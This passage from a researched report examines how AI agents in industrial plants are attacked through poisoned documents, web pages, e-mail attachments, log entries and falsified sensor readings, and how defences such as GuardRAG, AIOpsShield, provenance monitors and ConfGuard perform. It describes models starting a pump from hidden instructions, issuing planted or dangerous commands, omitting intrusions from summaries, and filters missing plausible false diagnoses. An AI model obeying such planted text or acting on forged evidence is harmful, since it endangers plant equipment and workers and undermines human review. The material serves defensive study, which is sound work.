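An attacker who knows about the defence can succeed more often. Jiao and colleagues used feedback from GuardRAG to select planted passages that were less alike, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without the defence.

GuardRAG never deletes a group of fewer than three documents, so it isn't designed to catch the single document used in ToxicRAG or the pair used in InceptionRAG. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may be too weak to detect when only a few planted passages are retrieved. The low attack success rates reported for GuardRAG therefore apply to the 2024 style of attack and are little evidence of how it would perform against the September attacks.

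GuardRAG can also delete correct passages. When Jiao and colleagues filled the knowledge base with correct passages in varied wording, and no attack was under way, the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72% because GuardRAG misclassified the agreeing passages as a coordinated attack. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, extra correct passages made poisoning less effective. Listing the same torque in a manual, a work instruction and a training sheet would give a plant that protection, but GuardRAG might delete all three and leave a single forged bulletin in the context. Nobody has tested this on plant documents, where many procedures for similar machines are nearly identical.

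### Who can write to a plant's documents

An attacker first has to get text into one of these sources. Zou and colleagues note that an insider could add false text to a company's private knowledge base, and that an outsider could edit or publish web pages that other knowledge bases draw on. The table applies the same reasoning to a typical plant, though permissions vary between plants.

| Entry point | Who can usually write to it | How it reaches the agent |
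|---|---|---|
| Supplier manuals and service bulletins | The supplier, staff who upload documents, and anyone who can impersonate the supplier or break into its website | A search of the knowledge base |
| Work orders | Technicians, planners and contractors with accounts in the maintenance system | A search for similar past jobs, or a request about the current one |
| Shift notes | Operators and supervisors, or anyone at an unlocked terminal | A search, or a request to summarise the last shift |
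| E-mail attachments | Anyone who can send e-mail to an employee | A request to summarise or answer the message |
| Web pages | The page's owner and, on some sites, any visitor | A request to read the page, or the agent's own web search |

Industrial agents already retrieve some of this material. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MindRAG, a system for analysts who look for faults in rotating machinery. The system uses real data from the process industry, including work orders and the notes that analysts attach to sensor recordings. To judge a new alarm, its agents can look up similar past cases and read what people wrote about them.

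The MindRAG study examined how useful the system was, not how to attack it, but its account of analysts' work suggests where a forged note could do harm. Analysts consider less than 20% of alarms informative and want fewer false ones, particularly those caused by faulty cables and sensors. A forged note that blamed an old vibration pattern on a loose cable would therefore be believable, and an agent that retrieved it could dismiss an alarm about a bearing that was really failing. MindRAG stores each note's date and author, which would give an investigator somewhere to start.

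Evidence for the other entry points is uneven. The two SCADA demonstrations below use e-mail attachments and web pages, and the maintenance-agent experiment covered under falsified sensor readings uses forged bulletins. Attachments and web pages also reach the model differently from stored documents. When a user asks for a summary of a particular file, that file enters the context without having to outrank other documents, so it automatically meets the first of the two conditions.

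### Starting a pump from a PDF and a web page

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the independent researcher veganmosfet showed on mock-ups how such a file could reach machinery. The researcher used an openly available MCP server that lets an AI assistant read and change plant values through WinCC, Siemens's SCADA software, and connected it to a simple imitation of WinCC with no machines behind it.

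In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for e-mail and for the SCADA system. An e-mail arrives with a PDF that appears to be a request for a pay rise but contains an instruction hidden from human readers. The engineer asks for a summary. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote one and then requested a tool call to switch on the main pump.

The assistant would normally have requested permission, but in the scenario the engineer had tired of these prompts and chosen "always accept", so the call needed no further approval. The damage the pump does to several machines in the accompanying story is fictional. According to veganmosfet, the MCP server had no bug. It executed the model's call, and the model didn't distinguish the text it was summarising from its instructions.

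The attack was possible only because the assistant had access to both e-mail, where it opened the PDF, and the SCADA system, through which it could start the pump. By connecting both to one model, the engineer gave anyone with his e-mail address a path from level 5 of the plant to level 2, past whatever separated the two networks.

In November 2025, veganmosfet, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, tried a similar attack on six models. This time the researcher wrote a small agent that could fetch web pages and a mock SCADA system with a few values, one of which switched a pump on or off. The user asked for a web page containing hidden text. All six models could be made to start the pump:

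| Model | What it took |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax-M2 | The same hidden text worked on all four |
| GPT-4o | Different hidden text |
| GPT-5 | Different text again, and noticeably more effort |

The model had standing instructions to prefer safe, read-only commands unless the user explicitly asked for something else. The description of the tool for changing values also included a warning that the tool controlled real industrial equipment. Neither stopped the attack, but they were the only safeguards, because the agent had no permission prompts.

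The two demonstrations show that the attack was possible against 2025 models, but not how often it would work. The researcher reported no success rates or count of failed attempts, and could keep rewriting the text until something worked. A real attacker might not be able to see whether each attempt had worked. The mock-ups also had no PLC, interlock or operator that might have prevented the pump from starting or detected that it had.

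### How well newer models resist

Developers now measure how their models respond to hidden instructions, and the results have improved considerably since those demonstrations. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports late-2025 results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. Rival models had rates as high as 92%.

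Anthropic has since adopted a newer benchmark, which it developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the results from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

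| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% for a single attempt, a tenth of its rate for fifteen attempts. The number of attempts matters in a plant because an outsider can email many employees, and an agent may reread the same work order every day. Anthropic helped design the test, on which its own models did best, but the involvement of two government institutes makes the comparison more credible than a purely internal one.

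In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads documents is therefore exposed to the kind of attack the model resists less well. The 3.77% doesn't contradict the 20.0% in the table, because the two figures come from different tests that count attempts differently.

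A model's resistance to attack also depends heavily on what it is connected to. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agent that clicks through SCADA screens could be closer to the graphical-interface case than the coding one, though none of these tests included a plant.

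The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result for the newer model, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, and they aren't, since an attacker can look for whatever the testers left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) similarly says that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

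Plants that want to keep their data on site may also choose models they can run themselves, which don't necessarily resist injection as well as the leading models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists attack success rates from May of 16.6% against Kimi K2.5 and 27.8% against GLM-5, both downloadable models, and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. This leaderboard is a weak source because it republishes scores from elsewhere. Four of the six models in the November demonstration were also downloadable, and those four took the least effort to attack.

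Repeating the 2025 demonstrations with Opus 5 would probably take far more attempts, and the same hidden text might well fail. But these scores measure resistance to hidden instructions, and the forged bulletin contains none. Bronder found that Opus 5 can repeat a planted false value when it has no other source to check. The documents that Lu and colleagues planted also made factual claims rather than giving instructions. An industrial plant could therefore choose the model at the top of the table and still have an agent that treats a well-written forged bulletin as true.

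## Poisoned logs, alarms and event records

An agent investigating a fault has to read the logs from around the time it occurred, so a poisoned log entry can reach the agent's context more easily than a forged bulletin, which a search must first retrieve. Those logs often contain text from outsiders. When someone enters a username that doesn't exist or requests a missing web page, the software typically records what they entered, since an engineer may need it to work out what went wrong. An attacker can therefore get text into a log by causing an error, without having permission to write to the log. Some logs also record the names that devices report for themselves.

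Researchers have tested the effect of poisoned records on agents that run computer systems or review security alerts. None of their experiments involved a factory, so applying the results to plant alarms needs a separate argument.

### How AIOpsDoom supplies a false diagnosis

In work presented at USENIX Security 2026, Pasquini and colleagues attacked agents built for AIOps, the use of AI to run IT systems. After an alert, such an agent reads the telemetry, decides on a cause, and recommends or carries out a repair. The simulated attacker could reach only the target's public web interface and didn't know which model the agent used or which inputs the system logged.

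A tool called AIOpsDoom automates the attack. It lists the pages and forms that accept input, then sends faulty requests with the planted text in the fields it can change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The errors also set off an alert, which started the agent. In the tests, the alert required more than 100 errors within a minute. The attacker could thus influence both when the agent looked at the logs and what it found there.

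The planted text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and proposes a matching repair. The repair harms the system by installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known vulnerabilities, or weakening a security setting. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking because the text offers the agent an easy way to finish its task, rather than telling it to abandon the task.

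In one run, the agent checked several measurements before it opened the web server's log and found the planted explanation. It then added the server's exact version number to its diagnosis, although the planted text hadn't mentioned it. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details make a false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer. This weakens human approval as a safeguard for agents that can only give advice.

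The team ran every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the attack succeeded, meaning that the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. A separate language model judged whether each trial succeeded, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes.

| AIOpsDoom trials (computer operations) | Attack success rate |
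|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking site | 82% |

Results differed between the applications largely because of their logging. On the hotel site, the attacker's text could appear only inside recorded web addresses, where standard formatting garbled it, and the agent often ignored the garbled text. The online shop produced more telemetry that the attacker couldn't alter, so the agent was less likely to encounter a poisoned record. GPT-4.1 resisted somewhat better than the older GPT-4o, but both are well behind current models.

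Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 detectors missed all the planted text, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15% of it. When the team replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections from public sources, every attempt failed, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. In 54% of those attempts, the agent identified the text as malicious.

### What AIOpsShield removes

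The team's defence, AIOpsShield, relies on most log entries having fixed wording with a few variable fields. Before deployment, the defender runs the same crawler and request generator as the attack, but replaces the planted text with a harmless marker. Outsiders can fill any field where the marker appears. A language model then writes a template for each entry with such a field, to separate the outsider's text from the rest. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the templates.

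While the agent is working, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent sees it. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell, for example, that one user caused fifty errors. Human operators can read the original entry.

When the team repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To check whether the agent could still do its job, they also ran 12 fault-finding tasks three times each without an attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. However, it failed every run of five tasks both with and without the defence, so only the other seven could have shown a drop in performance.

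The perfect score against attacks also warrants some caution, because the same program found the vulnerable fields and then attacked them. The test was therefore unlikely to expose a field that the setup had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can consult their own source code. They acknowledge that AIOpsShield may fail on entries with no regular structure, and that it can't stop an attacker who reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

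### LogJack: one attack set, eight models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models on the same 32 poisoned records from cloud computing systems, which included application logs, error reports and output from software builds. Shah added 10 harmless records for comparison. The agent could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran. Each model faced 160 attacks, with five trials for each poisoned record.

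The table covers agents that had permission to fix problems. Its first column of figures counts only trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

| Model (cloud operations) | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
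| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but in 31 trials it issued a dangerous command of its own. It issued no dangerous commands on the harmless records, which suggests the planted text still influenced it. In a failure Shah calls "sanitize and execute", Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Shah reports this behaviour only for Gemini, so it may not be common.

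Some harmless records described incidents that engineers had already resolved, including the steps they had taken. Shah used these records to test whether models would repeat old commands. Llama's 44% result shows that an agent can be dangerous without an attacker if it treats the steps in a record of past work as instructions, and a plant's closed work orders contain many such steps.

Telling the agent to investigate without fixing anything reduced the rate of planted commands to 30.0% for Llama and to below 2% for every other model. That instruction is easy to add, but it gives up automatic repair. Removing the agent's ability to issue commands would be safer, since it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

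Commercial filters did no better than they had against AIOpsDoom. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 poisoned records, Google's caught none, and Amazon's didn't inspect tool output. An openly available classifier caught one and also flagged a harmless record. According to Shah, all the filters detected the same text without the surrounding log, so the ordinary-looking timestamps and service names evidently kept them from detecting it in the records.

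Security companies have found similar weaknesses in products already in use. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Anyone who could connect to the assistant could write almost 14,800 characters into its logs without logging in. When the company's testers planted text in the logs and asked the assistant to debug itself, it detected the text, warned them and did not act on it. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

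Coding agents did worse in a June 2026 demonstration by the security company Tenet Security. The attacker sent a fake error report to Sentry, a service that collects software errors, using a credential that is public by design. When a developer asked the agent to fix outstanding errors, it fetched the report through an MCP server and ran the attacker's code with the developer's privileges (The Hacker News, 2026). The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents did this even when told to ignore such content. These claims come from a company that sells protection against the problem, but the attack route is the same as in the academic experiments.

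### Summaries that leave out the attack

A log-reading agent can do harm even if it cannot issue commands. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini as an assistant to security analysts. The model had no tools. For each log entry, it had to classify the event as harmless or malicious, summarise it, or recommend a response.

The study used 200 synthetic log entries per condition, of which 120 recorded an intrusion attempt. It added one of four kinds of text to each of those 120: a direct command, a false claim of authority, an imitation of the system's own trusted output, or text disguised as encoded data. It tested each kind with and without defences. The strongest defence marked the log fields as untrusted and restricted the model's answer to a few fixed options.

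| Planted text (security logs, GPT-4o mini) | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command, no defence | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority, no defence | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of trusted output, no defence | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| False authority, strongest defence | 33% | 24% | 20% |
| Imitation of trusted output, strongest defence | 16% | 38% | 10% |

The disguised text never worked. Direct commands never affected classification, though their success rate reached 15% for summaries under one of the defences. The strongest defence reduced the average attack success rate across all four kinds of text and all three tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

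Without a defence, attacks on summaries had the highest average success rate, at 38%, compared with 21% for each of the other tasks. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to summaries leaving more choices open to the model, including what to omit. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a classification attack had to produce a "harmless" label, while a summary attack also succeeded if the model omitted the intrusion. In the 96% case, the summaries never contained a "harmless" label, so software that looked for one would have missed every successful attack.

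Combining the defences also didn't always help. Marking the fields as untrusted reduced the success rate of the false-authority attack on classification from 68% to 15%, but adding a restriction on the possible answers raised it to 33%. That restriction prevents a misleading explanation from reaching the analyst, but doesn't change how the model reads the log.

### Why the success rates differ

| Study | Agent's task | What the planted text did | Models | Attack success rate |
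|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Find the cause of an outage and a repair | Gave a false cause and a matching repair | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 84–96% |
| Shah | Debug a cloud system and fix it | Mostly presented a command as a routine repair | Eight models | 0–86% |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Judge, summarise or respond to an intrusion | Claimed authority or imitated trusted output | GPT-4o mini | 0–96% without a defence |

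Two of these studies tested GPT-4o and reported rates of 96% and 52.5%. Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command, whereas Pasquini and colleagues counted any repair that matched the attacker's intention. Their attacker also caused the errors that the agent was investigating, so the false explanation fitted the evidence, and many copies of it could appear in the logs. Shah's records were written by hand, and some contained blatant commands. GPT-4o resisted one of these in all five trials, but when a record cited an invented company procedure, it issued the planted command in all five.

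The task mattered too. Text that offers a repair is useful to an agent looking for one, but not to a model deciding whether an event is malicious. This may explain why the most successful text in Pandey and Bhujang's tests influenced how the model interpreted the evidence. In all three studies, models rejected crude commands most easily and had more difficulty rejecting text that resembled normal log entries.

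That pattern also helps to interpret better results for filters. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, placed a filter in front of a model that responds to security alerts. The filter raised the share of attacks caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But the 200 attacks were harmful requests from public collections, reformatted to look like log entries. They were not false diagnoses, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop AIOpsDoom. The filter also increased the median processing time from 0.3 to 14 seconds, and the researchers rule out using it where the agent must respond immediately.

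All the models in these three studies are older than Claude Opus 5, and Shah's results vary so widely that it is risky to assume a newer model would behave the same way. The best models might now resist most of Shah's records, though perhaps not a believable false diagnosis.

### From server logs to plant alarms

The attack can work in a factory only if plant records contain free text, an attacker can write that text, the agent gives it weight, and a person or system acts on the agent's conclusion. These conditions are uncertain to different degrees.

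Plants do keep free text next to their measurements. The table shows a typical arrangement, though systems and permissions vary.

| Field | Who usually determines the text | Room for a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm code | The engineer or manufacturer who programmed the controller | None |
| Alarm message | The same people, sometimes with a device name or value filled in automatically | Little |
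| Device name or description | Whoever configures the device | Little, because such fields are usually short |
| Operator's comment on an alarm | Operators, or anyone at an unlocked terminal | Yes |
| Historian annotation | Engineers and operators with accounts | Yes |
| Fault description or closing note in a work order | Technicians, planners and contractors, and in some plants any employee who reports a fault | Yes |
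| Failed login or network request | Anyone who can reach the login page or service | Yes, if the log keeps the full text |

The comparison is weakest on access. AIOpsDoom's attacker needed only a public website, which a furnace controller shouldn't have. An outsider would usually need a stolen account, a contractor's connection or existing access to the plant network. The last row is the exception, because remote-access gateways and web-based control panels record failed logins much as any website does. An agent that reads only process alarms wouldn't see those records, but plants may combine the two types of data. Koutidis and colleagues describe collectors that gather log messages from PLCs, operator panels and SCADA systems into the same security platform that their language model reads. They haven't measured this setup in a plant.

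A maintenance agent has good reason to believe the text once it is in the context. In computer operations, text from outsiders seldom helps to find a fault, so AIOpsShield can remove it without losing much useful information. In a plant, a technician's note that a bearing was noisy after the last repair may be the best evidence available. Replacing it with "Comment#12" would protect the agent from a forged note but would also hide a genuine one. AIOpsShield might therefore work well on a plant's login records but badly on its work orders, where a record of who wrote each note would be more useful.

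A little evidence suggests that agents are less guarded with data in an industrial format. Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026), in *Stinging the Swarm*, trapped attacking agents in a simulated pump drive and tried to make them reveal their instructions or purpose. Three of the four groups tested revealed nothing when asked plainly. When the same questions took the form of a device value to write or a diagnostic form to complete, between 48% and 98% of attempts succeeded, depending on the group. The experiment shows that the format of a request can matter, but not that a forged alarm comment would mislead a maintenance agent.

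A false conclusion must then lead to action, which a read-only agent can't take itself. *PVDetector* (2026) includes the example of *LineMonitor*, an invented factory agent that can read SCADA data and suggest causes but must tell the user that an engineer needs to verify its diagnosis. An attack on such an agent would be more likely to succeed by hiding a problem than by suggesting a harmful repair, because an engineer can't verify an alarm that the summary left out. The results for security summaries therefore seem more relevant to a read-only plant agent than those for automatic repairs.

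An alarm that consists only of a fixed code, a time and a measured value leaves an attacker nowhere to write an explanation. *NLLog* (2026), a system for detecting unusual log entries, relies on a similar distinction. Under its threat model, an attacker can trigger entries and vary values such as filenames, but can't change the wording built into the software. An agent that receives only coded alarms already has much of the protection that AIOpsShield provides. A reader of Schneier's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) made a related objection, that production systems usually convert telemetry to a standard form before anyone uses it. The hotel site results partly support that objection, since garbled text reduced the success rate, but the attack still worked in 82% of trials there.

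Even with codes, an attacker inside the plant network might trigger real alarms in a misleading order or falsify the measurements behind them. The agent also has to look up what a code means, and an attacker who can't alter the alarm may be able to alter the code's entry in the manual. Plants that rely on codes for protection would need to guard the list of code meanings at least as carefully as the alarm system.

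## Falsified sensor readings and the maintenance-agent experiment

An attacker can mislead even an agent that receives only alarm codes and measured values by falsifying the values, as with the furnace thermometer that read 25 °C low. Plants had to deal with bad readings long before they used language models. One common check compares the readings with one another, because a single faulty meter will usually be inconsistent with the rest. An attacker who knows how the comparison works can falsify the readings of several meters so that they remain consistent.

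### How false readings pass a consistency check

Suppose a main pipe carries cooling water to two machines. One meter measures the flow to each machine, and a third measures the flow in the main pipe. The plant wants to know two flows but has three readings, so it can check whether they add up. Engineers write the relation between the readings and the true flows as

z = Hx + e

Here x is the state of the system (the two flows), z is the list of readings, and e is the small error in each meter. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. Its three rows give the first flow, the second flow and their sum.

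A program called a state estimator finds the flows x̂ that best fit the readings z. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values those flows would produce. If the residual is too large, the program reports bad data.

If the true flows in the two branches are 10 and 20 cubic metres per hour, accurate meters read 10 and 20 on the branches and 30 on the main pipe. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 13, the branch readings add up to 33 while the main pipe still reads 30. The best-fitting branch flows become 12 and 19, every reading differs from its fitted value by 1, and the size of the residual rises from 0 to about 1.7. If the attacker also raises the main pipe's reading to 33, the readings agree again, so the estimator returns flows of 13 and 20 with a residual of 0.

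Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works for any system of the same form. The attacker adds false amounts a to the readings, chosen so that a = Hc for some list of errors c. The readings are then exactly what the meters would show if the state were x + c:

z + a = H(x + c) + e

The estimator therefore returns x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals the old one, z − Hx̂. In the pipe example, c is (3, 0) and a is (3, 0, 3). The estimate is wrong by the amount the attacker chose, and the residual check gives the same result as before the attack.

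Liu and colleagues also proved that such an attack always exists if the number of meters the attacker controls is greater than the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With three readings and two unknowns, any two of the three meters are enough. A machine with only one sensor for each quantity has no spare readings to compare, so one false reading is enough.

The attacker also needs to know H, which in a power grid means knowing how the lines are connected. That information changes with maintenance and outages, and power companies normally keep it in well-protected control centres. Many of the meters are also physically protected. In simulations of the largest test grid, which had 1,122 meters, falsifying ten of them was usually enough to put a chosen error into one quantity. The simulations used a simplified linear model of the grid, and Liu and colleagues point out that an experienced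 operator might still notice something wrong.

### Explaining a false demand reading

An operator may rely on a language model to explain what an automatic controller is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether such explanations would reveal a false reading. The controller, a statistical program rather than a language model, estimated German electricity demand hour by hour from historical data and adjusted generation to match. At each step, a language model received the previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the next forecast and the controller's action, and explained the action in one sentence.

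The researchers added 600 MW to the demand reading for ten steps. The controller weighs each reading against its existing estimate, so the estimate drifted more gradually, to a maximum error of 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each wrote ten explanations during this period. None of the 30 explanations mentioned a discrepancy, called the reading suspicious or recommended checking it. At the last step, the reading was 52,780 MW and actual demand was 52,180 MW, but GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

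This is weaker evidence than the figure of 0 out of 30 suggests. The false offset was only about 1.5 times the controller's normal error of 403 MW, and the researchers didn't try a larger one. They also didn't run a simple statistical detector on the same readings, so it isn't clear that anything could have caught the error. Each explanation covered a single step, which hid the ten-step pattern from the model, and the researchers prompted the model to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. No operators took part. The controller could change generation by at most 5 MW at a time, which is negligible on a grid of that size.

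In a second test, the researchers chose 20 steps per model where the controller had moved generation in the wrong direction. The models justified the mistake in 80% to 95% of cases. The researchers had asked why the controller chose the action, so the models were doing roughly what they were asked. An operator who wants a language model to catch errors would need to ask it whether the action was right, and nobody has measured how much that would help here.

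### A maintenance agent for jet engines

In that study, the language model only described decisions. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) attacked an agent whose language model decides when a machine needs maintenance. They tested attacks through its documents, its sensors and both together, which makes their preprint unusually useful for comparing the two routes.

Most of the data come from C-MAPSS FD001, a NASA simulation of jet engines that wear out until they fail. A neural network reads 30 operating cycles of sensor data, called a window, and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. The training data cap remaining life at 125 cycles, so a healthy engine is labeled 125 until it has fewer than 125 cycles left.

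A second program uses a method called conformal prediction to add a margin of error to each prediction. It measures the network's errors on engines set aside for this purpose and chooses a margin that covers about 90% of those errors, in this case 27.9 cycles. A prediction of 70 cycles therefore becomes an interval from 42.1 to 97.9.

The planner is Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. It receives the prediction and passages retrieved from a maintenance manual, then writes a work order. The most important field is urgency, which can be "maintain now", "inspect" or "no action". The planner also chooses the parts, the technician and the time slot.

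The researchers tested three main attacks:

- **Text:** They planted passages that tried to change the urgency, for example by demanding an immediate replacement or by discouraging maintenance. A separate set left the urgency alone and tried to change the part number, the technician's certification or the time slot.
- **Sensors:** They calculated one fixed pattern of small changes and added it to every window of sensor data. No value could change by more than a set limit. The pattern moved the predicted life by 65.3 cycles on average, mostly making healthy engines look close to failure.
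- **Both:** They combined falsified sensor data with a passage that blamed the odd readings on a faulty instrument.

Each result for the planner comes from three samples of 100 queries. A text attack on urgency succeeded if the work order had the urgency the attacker wanted. A sensor or combined attack succeeded if it led to a harmful order, which was possible only for engines with fewer than 25 or more than 60 cycles left.

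### A true number and a wrong decision

A fixed rule determines the correct urgency from the interval. If the top of the interval is below 25 cycles, the engine needs maintenance now. If the bottom is above 60, it needs no action. Otherwise, someone should inspect it.

Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of an engine with a predicted life of 70 cycles. The interval around that prediction runs from 42.1 to 97.9, which is neither entirely below 25 nor entirely above 60, so the correct decision is to inspect. The planner then retrieves a forged service bulletin calling for immediate replacement and writes a work order with the urgency "maintain now". The order still reports the true prediction of 70 cycles of remaining life.

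A check on the reported number would approve this order, because 70 lies inside the interval. The attacker has changed only the conclusion the planner draws from it. To catch the attack, a check has to determine the correct decision for the interval and compare it with the planner's.

The printed rule doesn't quite fit the rest of the paper. The top of the interval is always 27.9 cycles above the predicted life, so it can fall below 25 only if the prediction is negative. The paper's estimate of how long a gradual attack would take fits a rule that triggers maintenance when the *bottom* of the interval falls below 25, and the software probably used that version. The engine in the example should get an inspection under either version.

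### Why an undefended agent scored zero

The defensive prompt included the decision rule. With this prompt and no other protection, the text attack (forged manual pages) succeeded against this agent in 29% of trials, the sensor attack (falsified sensor readings) in 54% and the combined attack in 67%.

Without the defensive prompt, the sensor attack never succeeded, but this is not evidence of resistance, because the planner ignored the predicted life. Qwen3-14B chose to schedule an overhaul in all 300 queries without an attack. The study never counts that answer as harmful, so falsifying the predicted life had no effect on the score. When there was no attack, the planner made the wrong decision in 68% of cases without the defensive prompt, compared with 41% with it.

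Text attacks still succeeded against the planner in 39% of trials, and the combined attack succeeded in 52%. Falsified sensor data can mislead an agent only if the agent uses it, so a low attack success rate means little in any test of an industrial agent that doesn't also measure whether the agent does its job.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a provenance monitor, a program that tracks where each value in a tool call came from and whether the agent may use that tool. The sensor attack's success rate stayed at 54%. The planner used a permitted tool, the work order was in the correct format, and the predicted life came from the plant's own predictor, so every item had an acceptable origin. The monitor could not detect that an engine couldn't have lost 65 cycles of life overnight.

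The monitor didn't reduce the success rate of the text attack on urgency either, which stayed at 29%. But it stopped every attack on the other fields, which had succeeded in 18% of trials with the defensive prompt. Tracking the origin of the urgency value may not have helped because the planner chooses it from three options, whereas a part number copied from a manual passage can be traced to its source.

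### Limiting how fast an engine can age

ConfGuard, the system the paper is named after, adds two checks based on the engine's condition instead of the data's origin. The first checks the engine's predicted remaining life before the planner runs. An engine loses one cycle of life for each cycle it runs and doesn't recover by itself, so each new prediction should be close to the previous ones minus the cycles run since.

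Suppose the last three predictions for an engine were 80, 79 and 78 cycles, made three, two and one cycles ago. Subtracting the elapsed cycles from each gives 77, so the next prediction should be about 77. A prediction of 70 would be 7 cycles too low, which the check allows because the network makes errors of that size. A prediction of 12 would be 65 cycles too low, so the check would stop the agent and pass the case to a person without running the planner.

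The main version compares each prediction with the median of up to 30 earlier ones, so a single bad value has little effect. It tolerates a sudden drop of up to about 20 cycles. The check adds only accepted predictions to the engine's history. It also tests for rising predictions, which matters because an attacker might want a failing engine to look healthy. A jump with an innocent cause would also stop the agent. For example, a predictor could produce an impossible figure from accurate measurements. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) calls this error a cyber-physical hallucination and distinguishes it from false data injection.

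A simpler check would accept any prediction within a physically possible range. The researchers tried this and found that it missed the most dangerous attack, because an engine can have 100 cycles left, but not if it had 10 left the day before. They calculated how often an attacker could cause harm with one falsified window while staying within each check's limits. With the fixed range, the attacker could cause a false alarm in 52.9% of healthy windows and hide the problem in 15.1% of windows from failing engines. With the history-based check, these figures fell to 4.6% and 0%. The calculation covered all 10,196 test windows and didn't involve the language model.

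The tolerance must be set carefully, because operators will get annoyed and switch off a check that stops the agent too often. The researchers aimed to refer at most 5% of an unattacked engine's windows to a person, on average. They first set the tolerance by treating each window separately, but a version with a history of five predictions then referred 14.0% of windows. Rejected predictions don't enter the history, so after one rejection the check compares the next prediction with older values and may reject that too.

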